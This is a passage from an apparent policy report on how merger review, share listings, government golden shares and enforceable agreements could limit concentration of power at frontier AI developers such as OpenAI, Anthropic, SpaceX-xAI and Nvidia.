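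Public markets may still influence the company through its share price. Anthropic's employees own shares, so a long decline in the price would make it harder to keep them. It would also make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. That gives shareholders some indirect power, but they are likely to use it to ask for higher profits. The Financial Times analysis that Mint cites suggests that a weak share price might not change management's priorities much. A board that resists such pressure could be protecting safety or its own mistakes, and public shareholders could not settle the question by voting.

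Scrutiny may help most before a company publishes its S-1. Anthropic added the founders' share during the confidential review, and Reuters reported it only in late September, about seven weeks before the shares went on sale. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, which left outsiders just over three weeks to respond.

California's attorney general could act earlier with OpenAI, because his agreement with the company entitles him to timely information about its operations. He could ask to see the draft S-1 while its terms can still be changed. OpenAI might object that a draft isn't information about its operations, but it would have to justify the refusal to its most powerful regulator. He and Delaware's attorney general could then check that the listing leaves the Foundation's Class N shares intact and gives OpenAI's executives no special share like the one Anthropic's founders have.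 If they wait for the public S-1, OpenAI's bankers may already be arranging meetings with investors.

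## Merger review and deals built to avoid it

A competition authority can delay or stop a merger, which gives it more power over a merging developer than almost anyone has over one that is listing its stock. Clearance for acquisitions is also nearly the only consent that Google and Meta still need. But the authority may use this power only to protect competition, and large companies have found ways to obtain a start-up's staff and technology without seeking clearance.

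### How merger review works

Companies first have to work out whether they must report their deal. US thresholds depend mainly on the deal's value. According to Consilium Law, companies in 2026 generally had to report purchases above $535.5 million, and purchases above $133.9 million if the companies themselves were large enough. EU thresholds depend on revenue, so an expensive start-up with few sales can fall below them. In the UK reporting is voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review deals that companies don't report.

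| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | FTC or Justice Department | European Commission | CMA |
| Main thresholds | Value of the deal | Combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion, with at least two companies above €250 million each in the EU; a second test uses lower figures | Target's UK revenue above £100 million, or a combined 25% share of some product; another test covers very large companies |
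| Waiting period | Usually 30 days; much longer if officials demand more documents | 25 working days, plus 90 for an in-depth review; extensions are common | None by default; a review takes up to 40 working days, plus about 24 weeks if in-depth |
| Legal test | The deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly | The deal would significantly impede effective competition | The deal may be expected to substantially lessen competition |
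| Who can block it | A court, at the authority's request | The Commission | The CMA |

The CMA can let a deal close and still require the businesses to stay separate. The data company Kpler bought a ship-tracking business in April 2025 while the CMA was investigating. Kpler had to run the business separately and promise not to share technology or confidential data, according to The Maritime Executive's *Kpler Closes Spire Maritime Acquisition as UK Proceeds with Investigation* (2025). An order like this would matter more for an AI company, because nobody can reliably undo the copying of a model.

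If a deal would harm competition, the authority can try to block it or accept a remedy, usually a sale of assets or a promise about future conduct. Authorities can treat the same deal differently, as they did with Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, completed in 2023. The FTC tried to block it in court and failed. The European Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to license Activision's games to competing streaming services for ten years. The CMA first blocked the deal, then allowed it after Microsoft agreed to sell the streaming rights to another publisher, Ubisoft.

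Authorities usually prefer a sale because they don't have to supervise the company for years afterward. But an AI model is difficult to sell off cleanly, since the seller can keep a copy and its engineers still know how they built it. A real separation would require the seller to delete its copy and let the engineers move to the buyer. A promise about conduct needs supervision, but it can cover problems that no sale would fix, such as how a chipmaker divides scarce chips among its customers.

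### What the competition test misses

Officials often start with a measure of how concentrated a market is, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

If the developers with 20% and 15% of the market merged, the total would rise by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600 points. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US authorities presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800, so the companies would have to show that this merger was harmless.

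If the largest developer bought a maker of military drones that sells no AI, the increase would be 2 × 30 × 0 = 0. Officials could object if other drone makers depended on the developer's models and might lose access to them, but not merely because one person would control both a very capable AI and a supply of weapons.

The same limit applies when a deal involves a dangerous capability. If a developer bought a start-up whose model was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, the authority could ask whether the purchase removed a future competitor. If several other companies were close behind, the authority would probably clear the purchase, even if the buyer's chief executive planned to be the model's only user. A developer that builds such a model itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos, doesn't need clearance.

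A merger of Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla may soon provide a real example. The companies were near a deal that could need clearance from the EU and China, according to Dina (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, had already thought a merger would very likely need EU clearance. A former Justice Department official called the risks of a challenge real in an interview for Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*. Yet the merger would barely change the shares of most markets because the two companies mostly sell different things, even though it would put rockets, satellites, a frontier AI developer, cars and robots into one company.

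### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

The SpaceX–xAI merger of February 2026 valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and was the largest ever recorded, according to *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (Wang and Roulette, 2026). It may not have needed a merger filing in the US. Consilium Law points to an exemption for deals in which the buyer and the seller are legally the same "person", a term that covers an owner and everything the owner controls. Musk and the two companies would count as one person if he held at least half the votes in each.

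SpaceX probably didn't make a US merger filing, because it said the two companies were under common control. US filings are confidential, so outsiders can't confirm this. EU and UK merger rules have a similar gap, because they apply when control changes or separate businesses come under common control. That is reasonable if the only concern is competition between the two businesses, since one owner could already have stopped them from competing. But the combination also made Musk less dependent on outside investors in AI.

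NASA, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies buy from SpaceX, and they may also have authority to review their contractors' acquisitions for security risks, according to Fox Business' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal valued at over $1T*. None of them is known to have imposed a condition on the deal, which is complete.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was different because Musk didn't control the seller. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to the Associated Press's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). In June it chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion, far above the US threshold. SpaceX completed the regulatory procedures in August, according to SatNews's *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August,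 according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The purchase closed two months after the companies agreed to it. An in-depth US investigation usually takes much longer, so officials probably let the purchase through after an initial review. No authority is known to have attached conditions. The companies had been training models together since April and released their first joint model in July, so a later decision to block the purchase would have come after they had shared much of their work.

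Officials had some bargaining power that they seem not to have used. SpaceX would owe a $10 billion fee if the deal was terminated, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Cracks A $60B Deal Within Days Of Nasdaq Debut*. If the fee applied to a termination after a regulator's objection, SpaceX could have justified concessions worth up to $1 billion to remove even a 10% chance of a successful objection.

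An obvious merger condition would have been to keep information about Cursor's suppliers from SpaceX's own AI staff. Cursor relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with SpaceX. OpenAI said it withdrew its models because it couldn't be sure SpaceX would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to weaken a competitor's new product. An enforceable information barrier would have made OpenAI's stated reason less convincing and might have kept its models available to Cursor's customers.

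### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In December the purchase was still awaiting clearance and was expected to close in the first half of 2027. No authority had announced conditions.

The Justice Department asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia gain control of an essential distribution point for AI and use it to harm competitors, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions came up alongside a longer investigation of Nvidia's conduct, which may not lead to any action. The EU could be harder to satisfy, but Hugging Face's revenue may be too small to meet the EU's threshold for merger review. The Commission might then need a referral from a national authority with the power to examine smaller deals. Italy made such a referral in 2024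 when Nvidia bought the software company Run:ai, and the Commission cleared that purchase without conditions.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and never require users to run their models on Nvidia's. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found that Nvidia's SEC filing contains the first two promises but not the last. Even the promises in the filing mainly protect investors from being misled, so a developer whose models Hugging Face treated unfairly would have little basis for a claim.

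The promises also leave room for favoritism. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarizes an argument by Tobias Mann, a columnist for The Register, that Nvidia could keep the platform formally open while giving its own products better documentation, earlier compatibility, more visibility or subsidized computing. Competitors could still upload their models, but users would gradually find Nvidia's products easier to use.

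Nvidia's promises should bind the company rather than depend on its chief executive. In November, Jensen Huang, who had announced them, lost his job for 11 days. He returned after the share price fell and President Trump lobbied for him, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. While he was gone, developers wondered whether his successor would support open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. An authority could turn the promises into binding conditions with little added burden on Nvidia, which says it intends to keep them anyway.

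### Taking the staff and leaving the company

A larger company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. It pays for a licence to the technology, hires the founders and best engineers, and leaves behind a legally independent company with fewer staff. The start-up can pass the licence fee to its investors, who are paid much as they would be in a sale.

In the US, hiring people doesn't require a merger filing, and neither does buying non-voting shares, whatever the percentage. A non-exclusive licence normally doesn't either, but an exclusive one can, because the authorities may treat it as a purchase of assets. A deal that combines hiring with a non-exclusive licence or non-voting shares therefore normally has no waiting period. Officials who object have to investigate after the engineers have moved, and they can't order them to go back.

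| Deal | What the larger company got | Review | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Most of the staff and a licence, for about $650 million | UK cleared it; Germany and the EU lacked jurisdiction; the FTC made inquiries | None |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | The founders, some researchers and a licence, for about $2.7 billion | No advance review known; the Justice Department reportedly made inquiries in 2025 | None known |
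| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | 49% of the shares, without votes, and the chief executive, for about $14.3 billion | No advance review known | None known |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | The chief executive, engineers and a licence, for $20 billion | No advance review known; the Justice Department later examined related conduct | None known |

The CMA held that a team of employees and their know-how can count as a business, so it treated Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger, but Inflection's revenue was too low for the Commission to review it without a referral. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court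 ruled that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

Authorities that reviewed these deals more often would not necessarily impose conditions on them, because many start-ups are small when a large company hires their staff, and an authority has to prove what they would have become. Nvidia's arrangement with Groq is easier to criticize because Nvidia already dominated AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* describes it as a purchase, though Nvidia formally licensed Groq's technology. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, officials could challenge that conduct without proving that the original deal was a merger.

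Meta's stake in Scale AI raised a different problem because Scale prepared training data for Meta's competitors, and its staff knew something about what those competitors were building. Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale soon after the deal. Meta's stake carried no votes, but that did little to reassure them, since Meta had hired Scale's chief executive and owned almost half the company.

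### Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

Partnerships can give a large company influence before any authority notices. UK merger law has three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, actual control of that policy, and a controlling interest. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a move from one level to the next. It spent over a year examining whether Microsoft had moved up a level at OpenAI.

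In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for merger review. It found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI's policy in 2019 but didn't later gain control of it. The CMA considered Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return in 2023 and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power. That dependence had fallen by early 2025, when Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. The CMA added that its decision didn't rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

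The reasoning fits the law but leaves a large gap. By the time the CMA started its inquiry, it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, when OpenAI was small. Microsoft could use that influence for years, as long as it never took full control. It isn't publicly known whether the CMA had seen the evidence about Microsoft's part in choosing OpenAI's new board that was later shown at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

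The CMA also declined to pursue Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It found that Google hadn't gained material influence, and that Anthropic was too small in the UK for the Amazon deal to qualify for review. Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously, so a new transaction might qualify. The FTC's study of these partnerships gathered information but could not delay a deal.

### Conditions that could also limit power

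Competition authorities have already imposed several merger conditions that would help disperse control over AI, but each condition has to address a harm the merger itself would cause.

An open-access condition would suit Hugging Face best. When Google bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, the European Commission made Google promise to keep Fitbit users' data available to competing apps, with the users' consent. A condition for Hugging Face would have to cover both the right to upload a model and the subtler advantages that Mann describes. It could require Nvidia to give other chipmakers technical information at the same time as its own engineers and to publish how the platform ranks models. These requirements would keep Nvidia from quietly deciding which open models people find and use.

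Google also had to keep Fitbit health data separate from its advertising data for at least ten years. A similar barrier could stop a company that rents computing power to a competing developer from sharing that developer's plans with its own researchers. An independent monitor would need to inspect access records, since outsiders can't tell whether an engineer has read a competitor's files. A monitor inside a developer could also notice that executives were keeping a model for themselves, but would need explicit permission to report it to anyone else.

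The FTC banned exclusive supply as a condition of Northrop Grumman's 2018 purchase of Orbital ATK, which made rocket motors that Northrop's competitors needed. Northrop had to supply those competitors without discrimination and keep their confidential information from its own missile teams. A similar condition for an AI chipmaker could also stop it from rewarding customers who bought its other products, though it wouldn't restrict what any developer does with the chips.

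Conditions can also give an authority power long after a deal closes. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 with conditions. *China erhöht Druck auf Nvidia*, published by stol.it, reported that China opened an investigation connected with that purchase in 2024 and announced a deeper one in 2025, during trade talks with the US. If China had approved the purchase unconditionally, it would have had less basis for investigating it later. But the timing also made it easy to suspect that the investigation served China's trade negotiators.

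### Is competition law the wrong tool?

Critics can make a strong case against relying on merger review. It begins only when companies make a deal, so the most powerful developer could avoid it by growing on its own. Officials trained to assess prices and market shares may know little about hidden loyalties or military uses of AI. More competition can also reduce safety. Competition law may even discourage developers from agreeing to slow down, because agreements among competitors to limit output are often illegal.

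Open access is better suited to a platform like Hugging Face, which hosts models already available to everyone, than to a developer with a dangerous model. The developer would need a security exception and would have a reason to use it more broadly than security requires.

If officials had more freedom to decide which mergers are politically dangerous, they might approve mergers by the government's friends and obstruct those of its critics. NDTV reported no sign that Trump had intervened in the Nvidia investigation, but he owns Nvidia shares and has publicly supported its chief executive. The narrow competition test gives companies and courts a standard for checking the government's reasons.

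Supporters of a broader approach reply that competition law has always had a political purpose. Senator John Sherman, the namesake of America's 1890 antitrust law, argued that people who wouldn't accept a king in politics shouldn't accept one in commerce. US courts have focused much more on economic effects since the 1970s. Even so, competition authorities can already demand internal documents and delay a deal, and few other public bodies can do both. Market dominance is also one way AI could concentrate power, so preventing it is useful even if AI could still concentrate power in other ways.

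It is probably better to use the existing test for access, information and supply, and to ask legislatures for a separate test where political power is the concern. British ministers can already intervene in a media merger to protect the range of views available to the public, even if the merger wouldn't reduce competition. With Parliament's approval, they added financial stability to the permitted grounds in 2008 and public health emergencies in 2020, and they could add control over advanced AI in the same way. They could then review a merger like one between SpaceX and Tesla for what the owner could do with the combined company, though the minister conducting the review might want some of the same power.

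## When the party with bargaining power is the danger

An official who can block a deal to keep one person from gaining too much power over AI can also demand some of that power in exchange for approval. Conditions on a deal achieve little if they only move power to the people who set them. A competitor can use a public-interest complaint to slow down a rival, and a company's leaders can write protections for its mission that mostly protect their own jobs.

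### What the US government has obtained for its consent

President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump had CFIUS review the deal again and approved it in June in return for the golden share. The share lets the president veto certain plant closures, as well as plans to move jobs abroad, cut promised investment or buy competing American businesses, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (2025). The share has no expiry date. It also has no economic value, as the law firm Cravath notes, so the government gained only control.

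The government used that control within three months. U.S. Steel told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop operating in November, though it would keep paying them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned the chief executive and said Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). The workers benefited, and keeping the plant open may have helped secure the country's steel supply, but the government was able to overrule a company's management with one phone call.

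The power is also unusually personal. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock." The Treasury and Commerce departments take over the powers under future presidents, according to AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. U.S. Steel had announced that the government would appoint one "independent" director, and Trump chose a lawyer from the Commerce Department.

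In August 2025 Intel gave the US government nearly 10% of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government did not get a board seat, but it can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip manufacturing.

That same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The deal is hard to defend as a security measure, because a payment doesn't make dangerous sales safer, and the government had no security reason to withhold licences for safe ones. The companies could have argued that the Constitution bars taxes on exports, but a lawsuit would have antagonized the officials who decide on their licences.

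In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because no statute allowed it. A negotiated condition, such as a golden share, avoids this obstacle because the company agrees to it. A golden share that gives the government a veto over a few decisions is much less than ownership, and CFIUS can act only when it has a foreign investment to review. Cooley and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they warn that golden shares could let CFIUS "effectively nationalize any U.S. business" connected to national or economic security. But frontier AI developers do take foreign money, so the government may have chances to ask one for a golden share.

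### Proposals and pressure at AI developers

As of December 2026, no frontier AI developer is publicly known to have given the US government shares or a special veto. OpenAI came closest. Sam Altman first raised the idea of public equity with Trump in 2025, according to the NOTUS report summarized in Thubron (2026), *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Officials held preliminary talks with several AI companies in 2026, though Anthropic reportedly took no part.

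By July OpenAI was discussing a 5% government stake in the company, then worth nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that none had said whether it would join and that the fund would probably need an act of Congress. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), which covers the company's next funding round, names SoftBank and MGX as investors and doesn't mention the government.

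OpenAI had its own reasons to make the offer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* points out that the company had delayed the wider launch of a model a month earlier at the administration's request, and that it was preparing to list its shares. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, thought the gift could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration. A company could therefore use a public stake to win favorable treatment, even if the government never demands a stake.

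The government put much more pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion. Anthropic refused. Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that can also stop contractors from using Claude in their work for his department.

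Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) compares two contradictory rulings from the dispute. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government in a case about a designation under a different statute. The majority held that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, and that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and updates.

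The department had a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, since a military may not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions it can carry out. But that doesn't explain why Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude too. The government also kept using a version of Claude after declaring it an urgent risk. So the California judge's explanation seems more convincing. Whatever the motive, the government was using its bargaining power to remove limits on how it could use AI against people.

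Anthropic later told investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It listed selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought political pressure could affect which models it releases and whom it serves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the prospectus.

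These warnings are weak evidence of persecution, because companies list almost every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. An official told Reuters that one of the disputes Anthropic cites, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, also covers OpenAI and other developers. The Pentagon dispute and the June export controls are better evidence that the risk is real.

### The case for a public stake

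Public ownership could still be worthwhile. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, argues that developers built AI with public data, research and infrastructure, so the public should share the returns. A stake would also pay the public more if AI companies became much more valuable while wages fell.

A 5% public stake in OpenAI would do little for ordinary people. At today's valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $7 a year. If OpenAI became worth $10 trillion, that would rise to about $59. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public share with board seats, which would pay ten times as much but also give politicians a direct say over the models.

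Critics object that the government would be regulating a company it partly owned. The federal government already gains when any developer does well, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, but a stake in one developer would also give it a reason to favor that company over its rivals. Altman's proposal that every developer contribute would reduce this problem, and Anthropic's alternative, a "digital dividend" paid from taxes on AI companies, would avoid it. But a future Congress could repeal a tax more easily than it could take shares back from a fund that pays every voter. The best public stake would probably be non-voting shares in all the leading developers, held by trustees whom the president can't dismiss.

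### Competitors who complain

Elon Musk already controlled xAI when he offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit in February 2025. If OpenAI's board had accepted, he would have controlled two leading developers. He told a court that he would withdraw the bid if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped the conversion. Several charities wanted much the same thing, but stopping the conversion would also have endangered the funding OpenAI needed to compete with xAI.

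An official can separate the merit of a complaint from the motive behind it by asking whether people with nothing to gain make the same complaint, and what the proposed remedy would give the person complaining. Critics with nothing to gain agreed with Musk that the charity was getting too little, but selling its assets to him would have concentrated power further. An attorney general could use his bid as evidence of what the assets were worth without letting him buy them.

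OpenAI made its own complaint in April 2026, a few weeks before the trial of Musk's lawsuit for up to $134 billion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, NDTV Profit reported. Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain.

Musk's bid and his ownership of a competitor support part of that complaint. But US antitrust law generally protects a lawsuit against a competitor, however selfish the motive, unless the suit is baseless. A judge had already found Musk's claims strong enough for a trial, although he later lost.

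Kwon also warned that the lawsuit could undermine the agreements both attorneys general had reached with OpenAI, which gave them their own reason to take OpenAI's side. A regulator that wants to defend its settlement may become too protective of the company it supervises, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter, and seven months later he sued OpenAI.

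### Insiders who can't be removed

One defense against a hostile buyer or government is to make a company's leaders hard to replace. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors also protects the people who sit on both boards. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

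Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a good argument for protecting the board from shareholders, since shareholders who could replace the board might have told it to give in. But Anthropic refused in February 2026, about nine months before it issued the founders' special share, so it evidently didn't need that share to resist. The trust already protected the board from public shareholders.

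The founders may also face fewer checks as the technology improves. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If that plan succeeds, the founders will depend less on employees who might object to their decisions, while public shareholders will still be unable to remove them. A trust with independent members can protect a mission without this problem if the company's leaders don't choose the trustees and someone outside can remove trustees who neglect their duties.

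### Safeguards for the power to set conditions

The EU's highest court has ruled on when a government may hold a "golden share", which gives it special rights over a company. In 2002 the court struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which let a minister withhold approval without precise criteria. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies because ministers could object only within a set time and for reasons connected to energy supply, and companies could challenge their decisions in court.

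Publishing the terms would have helped at U.S. Steel. The company's certificate of incorporation lists the president's powers, but the national security agreement behind them is secret, so outsiders can't fully check whether Lutnick's phone call was consistent with it. Publishing terms wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because the administration made its demands openly.

A law that let officials consider only whether a sale was dangerous would have ruled out the payments from Nvidia and AMD. The criteria in such a law have to be narrow, though. The statute used against Anthropic refers to the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the appeals court applied it without requiring malicious intent. By contrast, the SEC can review only disclosure, which may be one reason Anthropic could list its shares while fighting the administration in court.

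Dividing the power to consent among several officials makes abuse less likely, but the voting rule matters. Suppose each of three officials independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless deal for a bad reason and a 20% chance of failing to object to a harmful one.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a harmless deal | Chance of letting a harmful deal through |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 20% |
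| Any one of three can block | 49% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree to block | 1% | 49% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree halves both risks only if the officials are independent. The two departments that will inherit the U.S. Steel share's powers both answer to the president, so they should count as one. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring are more independent of each other because they answer to voters in different states, although both are Democrats.

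Court review helped Anthropic in California, but slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, about two months before that ruling, the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost there, and the administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. To be useful, a court would need the power to suspend a punishment quickly while it considers the case, unless the government can show an immediate danger.

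An expiry date would have made the U.S. Steel share less worrying. During the financial crisis, the government took shares in General Motors and AIG, then sold them once the companies had recovered. An official's veto over an AI developer should end after a few years unless the legislature renews it, and so should founders' special control. Protections that give nobody discretion, such as those for whistleblowers, can safely last longer.

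Finally, no approval should depend on political speech or loyalty. US regulators came close to imposing such a condition in 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. For an AI developer, the ban should also cover any requirement to train models to favor an official or a party. It wouldn't have stopped Hegseth from demanding "all lawful uses", because that demand concerned what the military could do with Claude rather than what Anthropic could say. It might have made retaliation easier to challenge, but only if officials had put their political demands in writing.

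## How to write conditions that can be enforced

An official can follow all of these safeguards and still end up with a promise that nobody can enforce. A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it gained:

d × e × S > G

Here d is the probability that someone notices the breach, e is the probability that an enforcer then acts and wins, S is what the developer loses if that happens, and G is what it gains from the breach. If d and e are both 50%, S has to be more than four times G. If a court would only order the developer to start keeping its promise, S is close to zero, and the developer gains from the breach even if everyone notices it. Most companies also worry about their reputation, and some directors keep promises because they think they should, but a condition meant to limit the concentration of power has to work on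 leaders who do neither.

### Comparing the instruments

The same promise can take several legal forms. One is a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. The table describes typical cases, and careful drafting can change many of the entries.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How a breach comes to light | Remedy | How it can change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
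| Charter provision | Shareholders, and sometimes directors | Amendments are public; conduct often isn't | A court can block or cancel the act | Votes of the board and shareholders, plus any special consent | Until the company amends it |
| Shareholder contract | The parties, and any outsider it names | The investor's information rights | Damages or a court order | Agreement of the parties | Often until a listing |
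| MOU with a state | The attorney general | Reports, meetings and complaints | A court order, after a lawsuit | Agreement of both sides | As written |
| Court-approved consent decree | The government body that sued | Reports by a monitor or the company | Contempt of court, including fines | The judge's approval | Usually a fixed term |
| CFIUS mitigation agreement | Federal agencies | Audits and inspections | Penalties, and possibly a forced sale | Agreement of the agencies and the company | Until the agencies end it |
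| Public pledge | Usually nobody, unless it misleads consumers or investors | Journalists and staff | Bad publicity | The company's own decision | As long as the company likes |

A consent decree has the strongest remedy for most purposes, because a company that breaks it is disobeying a court order and can be held in contempt. With a memorandum of understanding, the state first has to sue, prove the breach and win an order, and the company is in contempt only if it then disobeys that order. But a judge can issue a consent decree only in a filed case, so an attorney general who wins concessions by threatening to sue would still have to file the lawsuit to get one.

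A charter provision binds future directors and anyone who buys the company's shares, but outsiders without shares normally can't invoke it. It therefore helps to put the same promise in an agreement with outsiders as well. OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation and in its agreements with California and Delaware. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to remove the rule from the certificate, and the two states' attorneys general could still go to court.

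### If OpenAI broke its agreement with California

The MOU that the California Department of Justice published is much stronger than a pledge. Under clause 24, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes. Under clause 27, neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and the agreement has no expiry date, so a stock listing wouldn't end it. But the MOU sets no penalty for a breach and doesn't appoint anyone to monitor compliance.

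If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, a judge could order it to publish one by a certain date and fine it for contempt if it refused. Clause 12 would be much harder to enforce because it requires only that OpenAI "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Almost any measure would satisfy that wording, and a judge would struggle to specify what else OpenAI had to do. The state could ask for damages, but it would have trouble showing that a late report or a missed meeting had cost it money.

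California's most serious threat comes from clauses 22 and 28, which make its promise not to object depend on complete and accurate information from OpenAI. If OpenAI had hidden an important fact, the attorney general could challenge the recapitalization itself. But a judge would probably be reluctant to reverse it, because investors have since invested many billions of dollars in the new company. A judge could more realistically order that the Foundation receive extra shares or that some of its directors be replaced. The threat also works poorly against later misconduct, because OpenAI could break a commitment in 2027 even if the information it gave in 2025 was accurate.

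The MOU's drafting could give OpenAI further defenses. The MOU names only the attorney general and the Foundation as parties, although OpenAI Group has to carry out many of the commitments. The state could respond that the MOU defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation's subsidiaries, or ask a judge to make the Foundation use its power over OpenAI Group's directors. Having OpenAI Group sign too would have been simpler.

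The MOU also calls the commitments "Representations". Lawyers usually use that word for statements about what is true at the time, not promises about the future, so OpenAI could argue that some clauses only described its plans in October 2025. That argument would be weak for a clause about an annual report, and the words "It is therefore agreed" count against it, but the state had no good reason to leave the question open.

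If California settles the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November 2026, it could try to fix these problems by asking for a court-approved judgment that restates the important commitments as orders and binds both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

### Musk v. OpenAI and the right to sue

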